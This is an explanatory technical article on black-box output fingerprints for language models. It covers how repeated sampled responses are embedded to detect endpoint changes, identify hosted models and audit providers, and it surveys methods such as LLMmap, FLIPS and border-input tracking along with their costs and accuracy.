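# Black-box output fingerprints for language models

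## What an output fingerprint is and where it came from

An output fingerprint describes a language model through the text it returns. An observer sends a fixed list of prompts, repeats each prompt many times, and converts every response into a vector (a list of numbers). Together, the vectors represent the model's behaviour on those prompts. Researchers and companies use fingerprints to notice when a hosted model has changed, to check which model a service is running, and to estimate properties of a model its developer has not published.

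Such a method is needed because most people use language models without having a copy of them. Their software sends a request containing a model name to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves the model. The response depends on the weights (the numbers set in training), the precision at which the provider stores them, the software that runs them, the settings and the hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that any of these can change while the endpoint passes every ordinary health check on uptime, latency and throughput.

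Providers do not always announce such changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, say they can come from quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money, from further training, or from mistakes in implementing the settings. Model names also do not reliably identify the weights. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), services that resell many models routinely list the same weights under several names, for instance a dated snapshot and an alias ending in "latest". Providers also sometimes point an old name at a new version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues ran ChatGPT-5 twice through one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

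### Why one prompt gives many responses

Users can rarely tell whether a model has changed by resending yesterday's prompt and comparing the two answers, because an unchanged model also gives different answers to the same prompt.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$, the logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is:

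$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has only three tokens to choose from, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the first token's probability rises to about 87%, and as the temperature approaches 0 the software picks the first token every time. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different draw near the beginning can lead to a completely different text.

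The probability distribution over responses therefore characterises the model, and a single response is one draw from it. The distribution is too large for anyone to write down in full. Gao and colleagues give the vocabulary of the Llama-3 models as 128,256 tokens and 250 tokens as a common length for longer answers, which makes roughly $10^{1277}$ possible sequences. An observer can only sample responses, and needs some way to account for similarity between them.

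Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all of the randomness. Leshin and colleagues trace part of what remains to server load. Providers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the arithmetic can give slightly different results for different batch sizes. Gao and colleagues also object that audits that always take the top token check only whether the most probable token is still the same, while many users sample at higher temperatures and so depend on the rest of the distribution too.

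*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model: white-box access, which opens the weights to inspection; grey-box access, which exposes limited internal information, such as token probabilities; and black-box access, which allows only queries. An output fingerprint relies on black-box access in the strict sense, where the observer reads the returned text and sees neither weights nor token probabilities. Some methods query a suspect model in the same way but need more access beforehand. TRAP, for example, constructs its prompts from the parameters of a reference model (*One Sequence Is Enough*, 2026).

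### Definition and a toy case

The notation here follows Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*. Let $f$ be the model and $q_1, \dots, q_m$ the fixed prompts. The observer sends each prompt $r$ times and writes $f(q_j)_k$ for the $k$-th response to prompt $j$. An embedding $g$ is a function that turns a text into a vector of $p$ real numbers. It gives

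$$x_{jk} = g\big(f(q_j)_k\big) \in \mathbb{R}^p, \qquad X_j = \{x_{j1}, \dots, x_{jr}\}, \qquad \text{fingerprint} = \{X_1, \dots, X_m\}.$$

Leshin and colleagues describe this object as a "set of sets of vectors", with one inner set for each prompt. Each inner set stays linked to its prompt, and a repeated vector is counted each time it occurs.

As a toy example of the construction, suppose we collect three responses to each of two prompts and use a deliberately crude embedding with two dimensions, the number of words and the number of exclamation marks in each response.

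| Prompt | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a fruit | Apple → (1, 0) | Mango → (1, 0) | I would say pear → (4, 0) |
| Greet me | Hello! → (1, 1) | Hi there → (2, 0) | Good morning, friend! → (3, 1) |

Here $m = 2$, $r = 3$ and $p = 2$. The fingerprint took six requests and consists of the sets {(1, 0), (1, 0), (4, 0)} and {(1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1)}. Suppose the provider then alters the model, and the first prompt now yields "An apple", "A mango" and "A pear", which all map to (2, 0). The average for that prompt is (2, 0) both before and after the change, so an observer who had stored only averages would see no difference, but the full sets differ. This toy fingerprint would still miss a switch from "Apple" to "Banana", because the embedding counts words and ignores their meaning.

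Real fingerprints have the same shape but are much larger. Leshin and colleagues use 800 requests for each one, with responses of only a few tokens. The embedding model in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) produces vectors of 1,536 dimensions, so embedding 800 responses with it would produce about 1.2 million numbers.

Some methods don't keep the whole sets. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) looks for copied system prompts, the hidden instructions that an operator places before the user's text, and stores one average vector per query. Three samples for each of 25 queries were enough in its experiments. *One Token Is Enough* doesn't use text embeddings. It asks for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and records how often each answer occurs. This still fits the definition if each possible answer has its own coordinate.

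An output fingerprint describes an endpoint under given settings and on given prompts, so "the model's fingerprint" is shorthand. *AdaptPrint* (2026) writes the fingerprint as a function of the input and of the model under a particular configuration, which includes the system prompt and the sampling parameters. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* adds that, through a provider's interface, the traces may come partly from the serving software.

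### Origins

The method grew out of two lines of work from 2023, one of which compared models through their embeddings. In *Comparing Foundation Models using Data Kernels*, Duderstadt, Helm and Priebe (2023) compared models without first choosing a benchmark. They passed the same documents through each model, took the model's internal vectors for them, and linked each document to its nearest neighbours. This produced a graph for each model, called the data kernel, and two such graphs can be compared document by document. As a test, they trained two copies of BERT, an early language model, on encyclopedia articles, but left the articles about plants out of one copy's training data. The comparison identified the plant articles as those the two models represented differently, and to some extent articles on animals and natural places too. The procedure needs a model's internal vectors, so it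 cannot be used on an endpoint that returns only text.

The other source of the idea is a study of commercial services, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions from eight tasks, at temperature 0.1. In the best-known result, the models were told to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 integers, half of them prime, was a prime number. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between the two versions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638.3 characters to 3.9.

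Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. A reply to the study, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, called some of its methods questionable and objected that a model may have a capability but not display it in response to a particular prompt. The study's own figures support this objection. The June version labelled nearly every number composite, and a model that always does so scores 50% on a balanced set. The March version scored only 59.6% without the instruction to reason, so most of the lost accuracy had depended on written reasoning that the June version no longer produced. This weakens the claim that GPT-4's mathematical ability declined, but not the claim that its behaviour changed, which is the one that matters to users whose software has to read the answers. OpenAI employees conceded in July 2023 that some tasks might get worse after an update, as Scientific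 American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports.

Chen and colleagues' method of measuring drift matters as much to the later history as their findings. They scored answers by a different rule for each task: accuracy for mathematics, the share of direct answers for sensitive questions, and the share of runnable programs for code. Such scoring requires a known correct answer or a rule for judging, and it measures only what the rule covers. Comparing versions also requires a noise level. Kaplan points to two less famous figures from the study, the rates at which a single version's answers disagreed when it was asked again, which were 2.8% and 7.0%.

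In 2024 several groups replaced task scores with distances between sampled outputs. *Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models* (Helm, Duderstadt and colleagues, 2024) extended the data kernel to collections of models, including models that an observer can only query. An outside embedding function replaced the model's internal vectors used in earlier work. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) then developed the theory of perspective space, a map that places each model at one point according to its average embedded responses. Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of sampled completions could come from the same distribution. They tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and detected differences from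 Meta's released weights at 11 of them.

Leshin and colleagues cite the drift study as their direct motivation. Their system, Stability Monitor, samples an endpoint's outputs every few hours to make a new fingerprint, using the same prompts for all endpoints. It compares the new fingerprint with an earlier one by energy distance, a measure of how far apart two clouds of points lie.

### Other things that carry the name

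An output fingerprint records tendencies that a model already has, and anyone who can send the model prompts can take one. The word "fingerprint" also has other meanings in this literature, some of them nearly opposite. In Instructional Fingerprinting, which *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes, a model's owner trains it to give a prearranged response to a secret prompt. If a suspect model later gives that response, the owner has evidence of copying.

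Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify planted marks of this kind as watermarks for that reason, and for the practical reason that nobody can plant a mark in a model after its release. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between intrusive and non-intrusive methods. They also show that the vocabulary is unsettled, since one paper calls "instructional fingerprinting" what another calls "backdoor watermarking".

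A text watermark, by contrast, belongs to the generated text. The serving software adds a statistical signal as it draws the tokens, and a detector later looks for that signal in a given passage. Because a watermark shifts the distribution of responses, switching one on can change an output fingerprint. Gao and colleagues included watermarking among the distortions that their test detected.

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the network company Cisco and the start-up VAIL, describes the "behavioral fingerprints" most easily confused with output fingerprints. Two of its authors, Shah and Leshin, also wrote the paper on endpoint fingerprints, but the fingerprints in the two papers are different. VAIL runs fixed input tokens through the model once, fits a linear approximation to the resulting logits, and forms a vector from the magnitudes of the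 approximation's eigenvalues. This method samples no responses and needs the logits, which black-box access does not provide. Using these vectors, the study found that Qwen models made up 28.1% of the nearest neighbours of the Nemotron models that NVIDIA had built on Qwen weights, compared with 14.9% of the whole catalogue. This result is for logit vectors from mostly open-weight models, so fingerprints from sampled text may not trace ancestry as well.

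### Three uses

Detecting change is the most modest use. The observer compares an endpoint's outputs with its earlier outputs, or with those from a trusted copy of the weights, and tests whether the two distributions differ. This requires no list of known models, but it does not reveal what caused a difference.

Identification requires fingerprints of several candidate models, among which the observer looks for the closest match. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) separates this from an audit, which tests whether an endpoint is consistent with the one model its provider claims to serve, and warns that similar behaviour does not establish shared weights. Both questions arise with "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked some of them with a trained classifier and with model equality testing. At one reseller, the services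 sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically distinct from the official ones on two benchmarks of mathematics and science questions. A pass would have proved less than this failure does, because the test covers only the sampled prompts, and a reseller could serve the real model for those and a different one for other prompts.

The third use is to predict a property of a model. Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 variants of one Llama model. The training data for half of them included questions about politics and government, which stood in for sensitive data. They then tried to predict from the variants' responses which ones had been trained on those questions. Unlike the other two uses, prediction requires a collection of models for which the observer already knows the property.

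## Choosing the fixed prompts

The list of prompts limits which models a fingerprint can distinguish. If two models answer every prompt on the list in the same way, no embedding or statistical test will separate them. A prompt is informative when responses vary more between models than within one model.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, expressed this as two quantities. Let $d$ measure the distance between two responses. For a prompt $q$,

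$$B(q) = \mathbb{E}_{f,f'}\big[d(f(q), f'(q))\big], \qquad W(q) = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(f_s(q), f_{s'}(q))\big].$$

$B$ is the average distance between the responses of two different models, $f$ and $f'$. $W$ is the average distance between responses of one model under two configurations, $s$ and $s'$, which may differ in system prompt, sampling settings or only in the random draws. A good prompt has a high $B$ and a low $W$. Both are needed, because $B$ is also high for a prompt that makes every model's responses vary randomly.

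*AdaptPrint* gives an example of each way to fail. "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921?" has a low $W$, but nearly every model names Einstein, so $B$ is close to zero as well. A request for a romantic poem has a high $B$, but two poems by the same model may differ as much as poems by two models. The second failure is less serious for a fingerprint built from repeated samples. With enough poems from each model, an observer could average out much of the variation and might find steady preferences for certain words or forms, whereas more samples would not help with the Nobel question.

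AdaptPrint compares single responses, so variation between a model's answers to the same question affects it more. It therefore looks for questions that are "low-entropy yet non-trivial". A second language model writes them to fit the service under test. It is told to write a realistic request with three to five concrete details, at least one of which makes the best answer non-obvious. One example is which of two espresso machines to buy for a household where one person drinks lattes and the other experiments with light roasts, with little room under the cabinets and ten minutes to heat up in the morning. Every model has to settle the same trade-offs, so its answers stay similar across attempts, but models differ in what they put first and how they word it.

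Three such questions were tested with 27 candidate models, 12 of which served as targets behind 18 prompt configurations. Used singly, the questions identified 56.0%, 63.0% and 65.7% of the targets; together they identified 80.6%. A question picked at random from a public coding benchmark did substantially worse on a subset of the configurations. These scores also depend on two later steps, in which the candidates continue the target's answer and reply to a follow-up question, so they do not isolate the effect of the first question. Still, the spread of almost ten points between questions written to the same instructions suggests that following those instructions cannot guarantee a good question.

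### Asking models about themselves

For LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 promising prompts, some handwritten and some generated, and used a greedy search to choose eight that work well together. A classifier trained on the responses identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

Several of the prompts ask a model about itself. The answers are often false, but a false answer is still useful if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini claims to be GPT-4, while the Phi-3-medium models correctly call themselves Phi. Other prompts are harmful requests, since models word their refusals differently and refuse under almost any system prompt. Pasquini and colleagues also found that prompts of little use alone, such as strings of random characters, can improve the set because they provoke an unusual response from a few models that the other prompts do not separate. Scoring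 each prompt separately and keeping the best eight would miss such prompts.

In practice, services block some of these prompts. When *AdaptPrint* ran LLMmap's eight prompts through commercial safety filters, a jailbreak detector flagged four. A filter for off-topic requests, set up for 18 different assistants, rejected 133 of 144 attempts, compared with 3 of 54 for AdaptPrint's own questions. In the same paper's identification test, LLMmap identified the right model for 36.6% to 57.4% of targets, depending on the reference data. AdaptPrint proposes a competing method, but its comparison used long, realistic system prompts, whereas LLMmap's original test used simulated applications. Filters matter less to an observer who queries a provider's plain interface, with no assistant built on top.

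### One-word answers

Models answer a request for a random number in a narrow and characteristic way, even though any number in the range is acceptable. *One Token Is Enough* builds its fingerprint from ten such tasks: a random number from 1 to 100, a random number from 1 to 10, a favourite number, a random letter, word, colour, animal and city, a favourite colour, and a coin flip. Each task is written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 prompts. Each model receives every prompt 30 times at temperature 1, or 15 times if it is one of the most expensive models. The full survey of 165 models took 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

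Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its answers equally between two numbers has 1 bit. A uniform choice from 1 to 100 would have 6.64 bits. Across all model-prompt pairs, the median was 1.00 bit, and the most common answer typically made up 71% of the draws. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 most often answered 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

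A prompt's favourite answers must also differ between models, since low entropy alone would not rule out the Nobel question. The paper measures this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 37 half the time, the divergence is about 0.31. The paper split each model's responses to a prompt into two halves and found a median divergence of 0.075 between them, compared with 0.489 between halves from different models. The two halves are interleaved in time, so the lower figure reflects sampling noise within one collection period and excludes drift over weeks or months.

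The distances also carry some information about ancestry. In the paper, a model's nearest neighbour came from the same family for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. This method recovered the GLM and Mistral families well. But dividing the whole collection into 19 groups by distance barely reproduced the families, so the ancestry signal lies in close neighbours and not in the overall arrangement. Further training can also remove this signal. A Nemotron model that NVIDIA built on Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

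The 40 prompts gave an equal error rate of 7.3% when used to check a model's claimed identity. This is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from a Qwen model with open weights. Two halves of one model's responses are usually about that far apart (0.140) when averaged over all the prompts. The paper presents this match as a statistical finding, not as an accusation of copying.

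The paper compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model and found that ten pairs exceeded its threshold, the 5th percentile of distances between different models. This means the ten pairs are further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models, which is weaker than the paper's claim that they differ more than two distinct models typically do.

One-word prompts also require a model that answers immediately. The survey therefore excludes models that always perform hidden reasoning before they reply, including several flagship endpoints.

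### Random sequences

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by asking for a whole random sequence of 500 symbols, drawn uniformly from a set of two, such as 0 and 1 or "car" and "sun". The method turns the response into bits and calculates 57 statistics, most of them from a test suite that the US standards institute NIST publishes for random number generators. A classifier learns which deviations from randomness belong to which model.

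Long sequences help distinguish models because a model's choice of the next symbol is rarely close to random. Richardeau and colleagues found that, for most pairs of symbols, the two symbols' token probabilities were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps, one symbol was more than twice as likely as the other. Which symbol the model favours, and how strongly, depends on the weights, the system prompt, the temperature and the sequence so far, so a change in any of these can show in the output.

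This sensitivity is deliberate, and it is the opposite of what LLMmap needs from a prompt. LLMmap is designed to recognise a model under any system prompt, so it counts differences between configurations as part of $W$. FLIPS counts them as part of $B$, because it is meant for regulators who have audited a model in one configuration and want to know whether a service runs that same configuration. Its benchmark contains 237 instances made from 25 models, with different temperatures, system prompts and quantization levels, including a few whose weights have been edited to disable refusals.

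The first version of the paper reported 96.2% accuracy with eight queries, a figure that has since been withdrawn. Some NIST tests return no value for certain sequences, and the code filled each gap with the average for that instance, calculated before the data was split into training and test sets. The classifier could therefore identify the instance from the filled-in value. Without this leak, the original method reaches only 24.6% accuracy.

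Richardeau and colleagues then redesigned the method, with more training sequences and a classifier that picks the model, then the configuration. It now identifies 60.1% of instances with eight queries and 77% with 32. An adapted LLMmap reached 33% at best, but it trained on 40 samples per instance, compared with 300 for FLIPS, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. They developed the redesigned method on this same benchmark, so a test on new models would be more convincing.

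All of these figures are for targets that are among the known instances. With 10% of the instances withheld from the reference set, overall accuracy was 65.9%. FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from unseen instances, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Random flagging would be correct about 10% of the time. Most unseen instances differed in a single setting from the known instance that the classifier chose for them. Random sequences therefore work much better for identifying known instances than for detecting unseen ones.

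### Border inputs

The prompts so far are the same for every model, except for AdaptPrint's questions, which depend on the service's subject. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead search each endpoint for prompts that are especially sensitive there. On these prompts, which they call border inputs, two or more first tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the model's top choice.

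A tie makes a prompt sensitive only when the temperature is low. In the table's example, a model has two possible tokens, and an update shifts the gap between their logits by 0.01. The table gives the probability of the favoured token before and after the shift, calculated from the temperature formula.

| Temperature | Tied tokens (gap 0 → 0.01) | One clear favourite (gap 1 → 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
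| 1 | 50.0% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.0% → 52.5% | 99.9955% → 99.9959% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% (rounded) |
| 0.001 | 50.0% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% (rounded) |

At temperature 1, a prompt with two equally likely next tokens is hardly better for detecting a small model update than a prompt with one clear favourite. At temperature 0.001, the same update makes one of the tied tokens almost certain, while the output for the other prompt shows no change.

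Chauvin and colleagues prove this in general for small changes to the weights. The ability of the best possible test to detect a change depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which for two tokens reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{p_1 p_2\,(v_1 - v_2)^2}{T^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the token probabilities and $v_1 - v_2$ is the rate at which the change in weights moves the gap between the logits. With one clear favourite, the other token's probability falls roughly as $e^{-\text{gap}/T}$. This shrinks much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio goes to zero as the temperature does. With a tie, $p_1 p_2$ stays at one quarter and the ratio grows without limit. The exception is a change that moves the tied logits by exactly the same amount, and a random change to the weights has no chance of doing so.

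Exact ties should never occur if logits are real numbers, but they do in practice. The paper suggests that this happens because computers round the logits to limited precision and because small variations that come with server load can tip a near-tie either way. If server variation causes the split, a change in traffic could also alter the proportions while the model stays the same. The paper also reports that many endpoints behave differently at temperature 0 than the low-temperature limit predicts.

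#### The search and the test

Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking or B3IT, works as follows:

1. The observer sends many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows, and keeps those that return more than one first token.
2. The observer sends each of five such prompts 50 times and stores the tokens as a reference.
3. For each later check, the observer sends the same five prompts three times each and compares the new tokens with the reference.

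Three draws from an even two-way tie all give the same token with probability $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25\%$, so the search finds 75% of such ties among its candidates. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that three is the best number of draws as long as fewer than 75% of candidates are border inputs.

The simplest comparison declares a change if a token appears in one set of samples and not in the other. For $k$ tied tokens, $n_1$ reference samples and $n_2$ later samples, the probability of a false alarm is at most

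$$k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}.$$

With $n_1$ reference samples, the probability of missing a collapse from $k$ tokens to one of them is at most $k^{-n_1}$. With two tokens, 50 reference samples and three later ones, a miss is practically impossible, but the false alarm rate is about 25% because the three later draws often land on the same token by chance.

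The experiments therefore use a graded score, which is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the token frequencies) averaged over the five prompts. An unchanged even tie scores about 0.25 on average with three draws, and a collapse to one token scores 0.5. Averaging over several prompts makes these two cases easier to tell apart. For the same number of requests, five prompts sampled ten times each also outperformed one prompt sampled 50 times.

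#### Results and cost

TinyChange is a benchmark of small, controlled changes to open-weight models, made by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. On nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step.

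The claim of a thirtyfold saving comes from this benchmark. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks with B3IT would cost $2.20. The best black-box alternative, a version of Gao and colleagues' model equality testing that Chauvin and colleagues ran at temperature 0, reached an AUC of 0.61 at that price and needed $67 to reach 0.88. The ratio is fair for detecting that a small model has changed, but it does not account for everything model equality testing can do, such as comparing longer completions and using ordinary temperatures. An AUC of 0.9 also leaves both false alarms and missed changes. Hourly checks add up to 8,760 a year, so even a 1% false alarm rate would produce dozens of false alarms.

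Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints using 1,000 candidate prompts and on 76% using 2,000. Including endpoints that answer only after some reasoning raised the share to 78%. Every endpoint had an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the figures may not hold for the most expensive models. The method could not work on two endpoints because the provider hid the reasoning, including the first token.

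Before this survey, the researchers had monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set, checking each once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, a redirection of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two other changes may be related to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model. The rest have no independent confirmation. Nobody knows how many changes actually occurred, so the researchers cannot tell how many they missed.

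### One list for all endpoints, or prompts fitted to each

A border input for one model is of little use for another. Chauvin and colleagues found that when a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another endpoint were higher by a factor of 2.40 if both served the same model. If the models differed, the factor was only 1.07, which indicates almost no relation. A shared list of border inputs would therefore be insensitive at most endpoints.

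Once a change breaks a fitted prompt's tie, the prompt has a single top token and, by the same theory, detects almost nothing further. The observer then has to search for new prompts before the next change. The search cost under half a cent per endpoint in the monitoring study, but the new prompts were never run on earlier versions of the model, so the observer can't use them to compare the current model with versions the provider has already withdrawn. The old prompts are still worth keeping, because a return to the earlier weights should restore their ties.

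A fixed list is less sensitive to small changes, but it lets the observer compare today's responses with those of any model that has answered the same list, including models that are no longer available. The prompts also remain valid when the endpoint changes. Identification from stored fingerprints depends on such comparisons, as does any map of many models. The topic of the prompts also affects how well such a map predicts a model's training data. *AdaptPrint* shows that prompts fitted to a service can support identification too, provided the observer puts each new question to all the candidates, which works only while they are online. Each question requires five queries per candidate, and three questions cost about $0.044 per target in total.

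*One Token Is Enough* proposes rewording its fixed questions for each audit so that a provider cannot recognise them and send them to the genuine model. This assumes that a model's favourite colours do not depend on the exact phrasing, which the paper leaves to future work to test. If the wording does matter, each new version of a question needs its own reference data, and the fixed list loses much of its advantage.

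An observer who wants both sensitivity and a lasting record can afford to combine border inputs with the fixed list. Hourly checks with border inputs would cost an average of $0.52 a year on the endpoints in the monitoring study. If a check detected a change, the observer could take a full fingerprint with the fixed list to see which known models the endpoint now resembles. The observer would still need to run the fixed list on a regular schedule, because border inputs work at temperature 0 and would miss a change to the sampling software that affects only higher temperatures.

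## Sampling the responses and turning them into vectors

After choosing the prompts, the observer fixes the visible settings, draws $r$ responses to each prompt, caps their length, removes any visible reasoning, and embeds the remaining text as vectors. Each step affects the vectors, so two fingerprints are comparable only if the observer made both the same way.

### Settings and the spread of the responses

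Besides the temperature, many providers let the user set a value called top-p. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, then samples only from those. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, a top-p of 0.9 raises the first two to 73% and 27% and removes the third, so no response begins with it.

Temperature has a strong effect on wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts and found that, at temperature 0, distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. At 0.7, almost every run produced a new text, and the word overlap between texts fell below 0.52, on a scale where 1 means the texts use the same words.

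Whole-response embeddings vary much less. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from 42 models at temperature 1. The average similarity between embeddings of responses to the same prompt was 0.821, where 1 is the maximum. Responses to a reworded prompt were almost as close to the original ones, at 0.781. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each. It reports similarity on a 0-to-1 scale. Converted back to cosine similarity, the averages were 0.86 for GPT-5 and 0.94 for Gemini 3 Flash. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable because they used different embedding models.

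How much a model's responses vary also carries information about the model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sampled 50 responses to each of 100 prompts from 38 models and measured how far apart each model's responses were. The ranking of models from least to most varied was moderately consistent across prompts. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for full agreement, was 0.357 for embedding distances and 0.538 for a distance computed by compressing the texts.

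Raising the temperature increases the variety of some models' responses more than others'. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested five temperatures and four values of top-p on a group of OLMo models. Top-p had no consistent effect on how similar the stories were. Temperature noticeably affected only one model, a version from the supervised fine-tuning stage, whose self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.

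Temperature 1 is a natural choice for a fingerprint because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Dalla Pria and colleagues also give it as the default in both OpenAI's and Google's interfaces. Whatever the temperature, it has to stay the same, although a small accidental change may go unnoticed for a while. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the top token's probability in the three-token example only from 77% to 82%. When Leshin and colleagues made this change on a test endpoint, their monitor needed 18 fingerprints to flag it.

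### What makes repeated responses dependent

The theory of output fingerprints usually assumes that repeated responses to a prompt are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from one distribution and that one response carries no information about the random draw behind the next. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) and *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) both make this assumption. Real endpoints satisfy it only approximately.

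Routing can violate the assumption that responses are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose a provider runs two machines, and the model answers "No" to some prompt 60% of the time on one and 70% on the other because of small numerical differences. If the provider assigns each request to either machine with equal probability, the responses are still independent draws from a mixture with 65% "No". But if all of Monday's requests go to the first machine and all of Tuesday's to the second, the fingerprints from the two days will differ even though the provider has changed nothing. Taking more samples each day would only make this spurious difference clearer.

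Server load has a similar effect because it changes the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. After the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

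At higher temperatures the same numerical variation shifts the probabilities from which the software draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the shifts were negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The temperature formula accounts for this pattern. If one token's logit moves by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ moves by about

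$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{T}\,\delta.$$

At temperature 1, this is $0.25\,\delta$ for a token with a probability of 50%, but only about $0.01\,\delta$ for one with a probability of 99%. The state of the server therefore affects prompts with several plausible first tokens more than prompts with one very likely first token.

Caching can also make a response depend on earlier requests. Servers store intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way, as repeated fingerprinting prompts do. Reuse can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect at temperature 0, with one request at a time. Repeated runs without reuse produced identical tokens in all ten configurations. But for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the cached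 and recomputed outputs differed in 37.4% of episodes at 16-bit precision and 82.5% at 4-bit precision.

Those episodes were long tasks of about ten requests each, with thousands of tokens of context, so one-token answers would differ far less often. The result is still relevant to whether responses are independent, because the output depended on what the server had processed before. With the serving software's default cache and four-bit weights, two runs of the same workload differed in 20.0% to 28.7% of episodes, depending on episode order.

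A fixed random seed does not solve the problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draw but not the numerical variation. Sending the same seed with every repeat would also harm a fingerprint, because it could produce $r$ copies of a single draw.

Spacing out the requests helps more. Dalla Pria and colleagues waited 60 seconds between repeats of a question. Leshin and colleagues instead assign each prompt to one thread, which sends all of its repeats, and typically finish a fingerprint within ten minutes. All the samples for a prompt may therefore come from a short period when the server is in one state. An observer could instead cycle through the whole list of prompts repeatedly, which would spread each prompt's samples over the full ten minutes without adding requests. This would not remove differences between a quiet night and a busy afternoon.

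### Length limits and reasoning

A cap on response length saves money, but it can change what the observer embeds. If one endpoint cuts its answers at 200 tokens and another at 2,000, the distance between whole-response embeddings will partly reflect the difference in caps. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* allowed 2,048 tokens. Dalla Pria and colleagues checked that none of their 5,400 responses had hit a length limit, and GPT-5's answers to the plain questions averaged 1,586 tokens.

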